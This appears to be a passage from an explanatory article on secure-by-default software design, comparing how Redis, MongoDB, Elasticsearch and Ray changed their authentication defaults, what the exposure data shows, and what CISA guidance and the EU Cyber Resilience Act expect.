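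Generating a password automatically adds a step that can fail. Elastic's 8.0.0 release notes describe a bug on some ARM computers, including Apple's M1 machines, where Elasticsearch didn't generate the password on first start. The operator had to create one with a separate tool. Because security was on, the bug presumably locked the operator out instead of letting strangers in.

Elastic changed the default in a major version, 8.0, when operators already expected some things to break. Its summary of that release describes headers that let programs written for version 7 keep sending requests in the older format. The headers help with the other changes, but a program that never sent a password still has to start sending one.

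### Ray: a disputed flaw, then a token

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, for running Python programs across many machines, including programs that train and run AI models. Users send work to a Ray cluster through a dashboard and a jobs interface, and the cluster runs whatever code it receives.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* says researchers at the security company Bishop Fox reported the missing authentication in August 2023. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, published on November 28, 2023, marks the entry as "Disputed". It records the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

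The entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Ray had no built-in token authentication before 2.52.0, so the releases between 2.8.0 and 2.52.0 had the same weakness. An operator who checked only the version number could have upgraded from 2.8.0 to 2.9 and wrongly assumed the problem was gone.

Anyscale explained its position in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), two days after the entry appeared. Ray's purpose is to run code for its users, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told operators to keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on a "facade of security". It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defense.

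The attacks on exposed Ray clusters became known as ShadowRay. Wiz dates the first exploitation to September 2023. If that is right, attackers were already using open clusters when Anyscale wrote that the missing authentication was not a bug.

Ray added the promised token authentication two years later, in version 2.52.0 of November 2025, but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a vulnerability in its own right and rates it 9.3 out of 10. The earlier record had classed the problem as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. VulnCheck's category, an insecure default, describes the problem much better.

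A different flaw showed why a trusted network may not be enough. According to Saglam's Anyscale post *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), Ray tried to keep web pages from reaching a cluster on a developer's laptop by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making a request. Ray rejected requests whose header began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do, but Firefox and Safari let a script on a page change that header.

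An attacker combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's website and a program on the user's machine as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the machine of a developer who opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement. Version 2.52.0 replaced the header check, and CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026.

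As in the browser attack on OpenClaw, the request comes from the user's own machine. Saglam recommends token authentication because a script from another site can't read or guess the token. He describes isolation and authentication as complementary, which goes further than Anyscale's reluctant promise in 2023.

As of November 2026, token authentication is on by default for some clusters, and Ray plans to extend it to the rest:

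| Ray version | What happens if the operator sets nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | The cluster has no token authentication |
| 2.52.0 | Token authentication exists but is off |
| 2.59 | A cluster that a script starts locally gets a token; `ray start --head` starts open, with a warning, if no token exists |
| 2.61 | Every cluster requires a token; `ray start --head` refuses to start without one |

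pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics, dates version 2.59.0 to October 2, 2026. The newest release on PyPI, the Python package index, was 2.60.1, so 2.61 may not be out yet.

Version 2.59 changed the default only partly, which can cause failures. According to Ray's documentation from mid-November, a head node, which coordinates the cluster, turns authentication on if it finds a token on its machine, but worker nodes don't. A worker started on the same machine, with the same token file available, therefore fails to join until the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Creating a token for one project could stop another project's cluster from working.

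Ray's development documentation for 2.61 removes this inconsistency and specifies what happens when a client and a cluster have different authentication settings. A cluster that requires a token rejects clients with authentication off, and a cluster with authentication off rejects clients that send a token. The second rejection is inconvenient, but it prevents users from working on an open cluster that they believe is protected.

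The refusal can also affect operators who use a reverse proxy. When authentication is off, Ray's dashboard rejects any request with an Authorization header. A proxy that adds that header for another purpose has to remove it before forwarding the request.

The projects' changes give different results when an operator opens the network and sets nothing else:

| Software | New default | If the operator makes it listen on all interfaces |
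|---|---|---|
| Redis 3.2.0 | Refuses outside callers if no password or address is set | Open without a password |
| MongoDB 3.6 | Listens on localhost | Open without a password |
| Elasticsearch 8.0 | Requires a password and generates one | Still requires a password |
| Ray 2.61 | Requires a token | Still requires a token |

The first two changes protect people who never touch the settings. The last two also protect people who need remote access and stop changing the settings as soon as it works.

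### Did the new defaults reduce exposure?

The code shows that a stranger could use an unconfigured early Redis server over the network, but would get an error from version 3.2.0. It is much harder to tell how far these changes reduced the number of exposed servers, because operators override defaults and old versions stay in service.

*NoSQL Breakdown*, a 2020 study, scanned 67,725,641 internet addresses at several cloud providers between October 2019 and March 2020. It found 12,276 misconfigured databases, or about one for every 5,500 addresses. It also linked 742 potentially vulnerable websites to databases that let anonymous visitors write data, so an intruder could alter those sites as well as read what they stored.

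That count shows that open databases were still common two years after MongoDB 3.6 and almost four years after Redis 3.2.0, but it doesn't show whether the new defaults worked. Most of the scanned addresses probably had no database, so the rate isn't the share of databases that were open. To judge a default, we would need the number of open and protected servers for each version.

Trend Micro's 2020 count of more than 8,000 unsecured Redis servers has the same limitation. The company also says that a fake ransomware called Fairware had earlier targeted 18,000 such servers. The two figures don't show that exposure fell by more than half, because the earlier one counts the targets of an attack and the later one comes from a search of the cloud.

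Even a careful series of scans could mislead. Suppose 100,000 servers run a database, 10% are open under the old default, and the new default cuts that to 1%. The number of open servers then depends on how quickly people upgrade and how fast the software spreads:

| Situation | Open on the old version | Open on the new version | Total open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, 100,000 servers | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
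| 30% have the new version | 7,000 | 300 | 7,300 |
| The number of servers doubles and half have the new version | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

In the last row, the total has risen by 10% even though the default reduces the risk by 90% wherever it applies. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the change had failed.

Comparing versions avoids that problem but creates another, because careful operators tend to upgrade sooner. Suppose careful operators leave 2% of their servers open and the rest leave 18% open. If only the careful ones upgrade, a scan would find 2% of servers on the new version open and 18% of those on the old one. The new version would look nine times safer even if its default had no effect.

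The error can also go the other way. Operators often keep their old configuration file when they upgrade, and if that file sets the server to listen on all interfaces, the new default does not apply. A scan would count the server as a new version that is still open.

MongoDB changed its default in two stages, which allows a better comparison. From version 2.6 until 3.6, official Linux packages listened only on localhost by default, while other copies of the same version listened on all interfaces. A researcher who knew how each server had been installed could compare exposure within a single version, separating the effect of the default from other changes between versions. People who install from packages may still differ from those who unpack an archive, and an outside scan may not reveal which method they used.

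Download figures for Ray suggest that many clusters will keep using the old default for months. According to pepy.tech, version 2.56.1 accounted for 14% of downloads over the most recent quarter and version 2.55.1 for about 10%. Version 2.55.1 dates from April 22, 2026, according to piwheels' *ray*, a package listing. Neither version turns authentication on by default. The figures include automated builds that download the same version repeatedly, and they don't show that users were avoiding version 2.59.0, which had only just come out.

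### Why maintainers ship software open

Software most often ships open to make the first run quick. A developer comparing three databases in an afternoon may drop the one that requires a password before it stores anything. Sanfilippo gave this reason for letting Redis listen on all interfaces when started without a configuration file, since people who started it that way were probably developers. A generated credential reduces the setup work on a single machine, but someone with a cluster of 50 machines still has to copy it to each one.

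Redis and Ray also assumed a trusted network. In a typical web application, visitors connect to the web server, and only the web server connects to Redis. If the firewall is configured correctly, a password on Redis seems redundant. The assumption often held when developers made it, but it fails when someone moves the server to a cloud machine with a public address, and the software gives no warning.

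Compatibility then makes an open default hard to change. By the time maintainers reconsider, thousands of programs connect without a password, and an upgrade that requires one will break them. MongoDB listed its new default address under compatibility changes, and Ray told operators to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61. Cisco gives a similar reason for DefenseClaw's open defaults. A project can therefore spare itself and its users a lot of trouble by choosing a closed default in its first release, before many clients depend on an open one.

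Elastic also had a commercial reason to leave authentication out of its free version. A company that gives away its software needs something to sell, and large customers will pay for access control. But this left the people least likely to pay, such as students and small companies, without authentication, and they may also be the least likely to have someone who can secure a network by other means.

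Ray's maintainers also worried that a weak protection would make users careless. The worry is reasonable, because everyone in a cluster shares the same Ray token, it never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted over HTTP. An operator who exposed a cluster to the internet because it had a token would be making a mistake, and Ray's documentation warns against doing so without encryption. Nobody appears to have measured how often operators make this mistake, so it is hard to weigh against the clusters that strangers entered because there was no token.

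### Should security be the operator's job?

Haber wrote that even with safer defaults on the way, the operator would always be responsible for securing Redis. Ray's security guidance similarly puts responsibility on developers and platform providers. Because Ray runs any code it receives and doesn't distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection", developers have to build their applications with that in mind, and providers have to isolate clusters from each other.

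This view has a good argument behind it, because the operator knows which machines should connect, what the data is worth and which protections are already in place, and the maintainer doesn't. The software can't reliably detect whether it is behind a firewall. A general default will therefore be wrong for many people, and those it inconveniences may have made no mistake. Sanfilippo admitted favoring users who know what they are doing over those who don't, because he thought the second group should read the manual.

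Authentication also protects a system like Ray less than it seems to. Anyone with the token can run any code on the cluster, so the token can't stop one team from reading another team's data. Only separate clusters on separate networks can do that. Operators who already isolate teams this way gain little from a token, and the rest remain at risk even if they use one.

Setting passwords can also take a lot of time in total. If setting one takes a minute and one installation in 10,000 would otherwise end up exposed, operators would spend about 167 hours to prevent a single exposure. That time would be wasted if the one server held only test data.

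But an exposure often harms someone other than the person who saved the minute. If a clinic leaves a database open, its patients lose their privacy, and they had no chance to read the manual. A leaked customer database can easily do more harm than 167 hours of extra work. If the software generates the password automatically and the operator needs only five seconds to copy it, the total falls to about 14 hours.

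Sanfilippo's observations weaken the idea that operators accept the risk. He found that most exposed servers were open because nobody had thought about it, so their operators hadn't made a decision. He also predicted that people would delete a safety setting as soon as it blocked a connection. Protected mode improves on this by explaining the choice when it blocks the connection.

The argument about Ray's token also rests on a confusion between isolating colleagues from each other and keeping out strangers. A token can't do the first, but it can do the second, and strangers were the people entering exposed clusters. It also protects against requests from inside the trusted network, such as those sent by a malicious web page in a developer's browser.

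Whatever the default, operators still have to restrict the network, replace credentials and decide which users to trust. Maintainers have less to do, but a changed default applies to every new installation, including those whose operators will never read the security page. It therefore makes sense for maintainers to close access by default and let operators decide where to open it.

### What CISA and the European Union expect

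CISA and partner agencies take this position in their Secure by Design guidance, first published in April 2023. They ask manufacturers to ship products with important protections already on, at no extra charge. They also recommend replacing hardening guides, which list the steps that make an open product safe, with loosening guides, which explain what the customer risks by turning off a protection in a safe product.

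Hardening and loosening guides can contain the same settings, but someone who skips a hardening guide has an open server, while someone who skips a loosening guide has a closed one. Ray's instructions for opting out of authentication in 2.61 are a loosening guide. They give the setting, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. MongoDB's 3.6 release notes explained how to open the network but, according to the documentation ticket, lacked the warning about authentication.

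CISA's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is law. It covers products with digital elements, including software, that companies supply commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks of each product and, where the requirement applies, ship it with a secure default configuration. Users must also be able to reset the product to its original state.

As a narrow exception, a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a product made specially for that customer. A company that sells the same gateway to everyone couldn't rely on this exception just because its customers are businesses.

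The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from September 11, 2026. The remaining obligations, including secure defaults, apply from December 11, 2027. Products on the market before that date must meet the design requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward, but the reporting duty covers them too.

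The Act doesn't specify which settings count as secure, but it does require protection against unauthorized access through suitable controls, such as authentication. A product that becomes open as soon as its operator allows remote connections would therefore be hard to defend, although its manufacturer could argue that listening on localhost without a password, as in MongoDB 3.6, is secure enough.

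The Act treats open-source software differently depending on who supplies it and why. The manufacturer's obligations don't apply to a volunteer who publishes a gateway and makes no money from it, or to someone who only contributes code to another person's project. Foundations and other organizations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face the Act's fines.

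A company that builds a commercial product from open-source parts is responsible for the whole product. If it sells a gateway based on a project that leaves authentication off by default, it has to turn authentication on before shipping and can't blame the project for the default.
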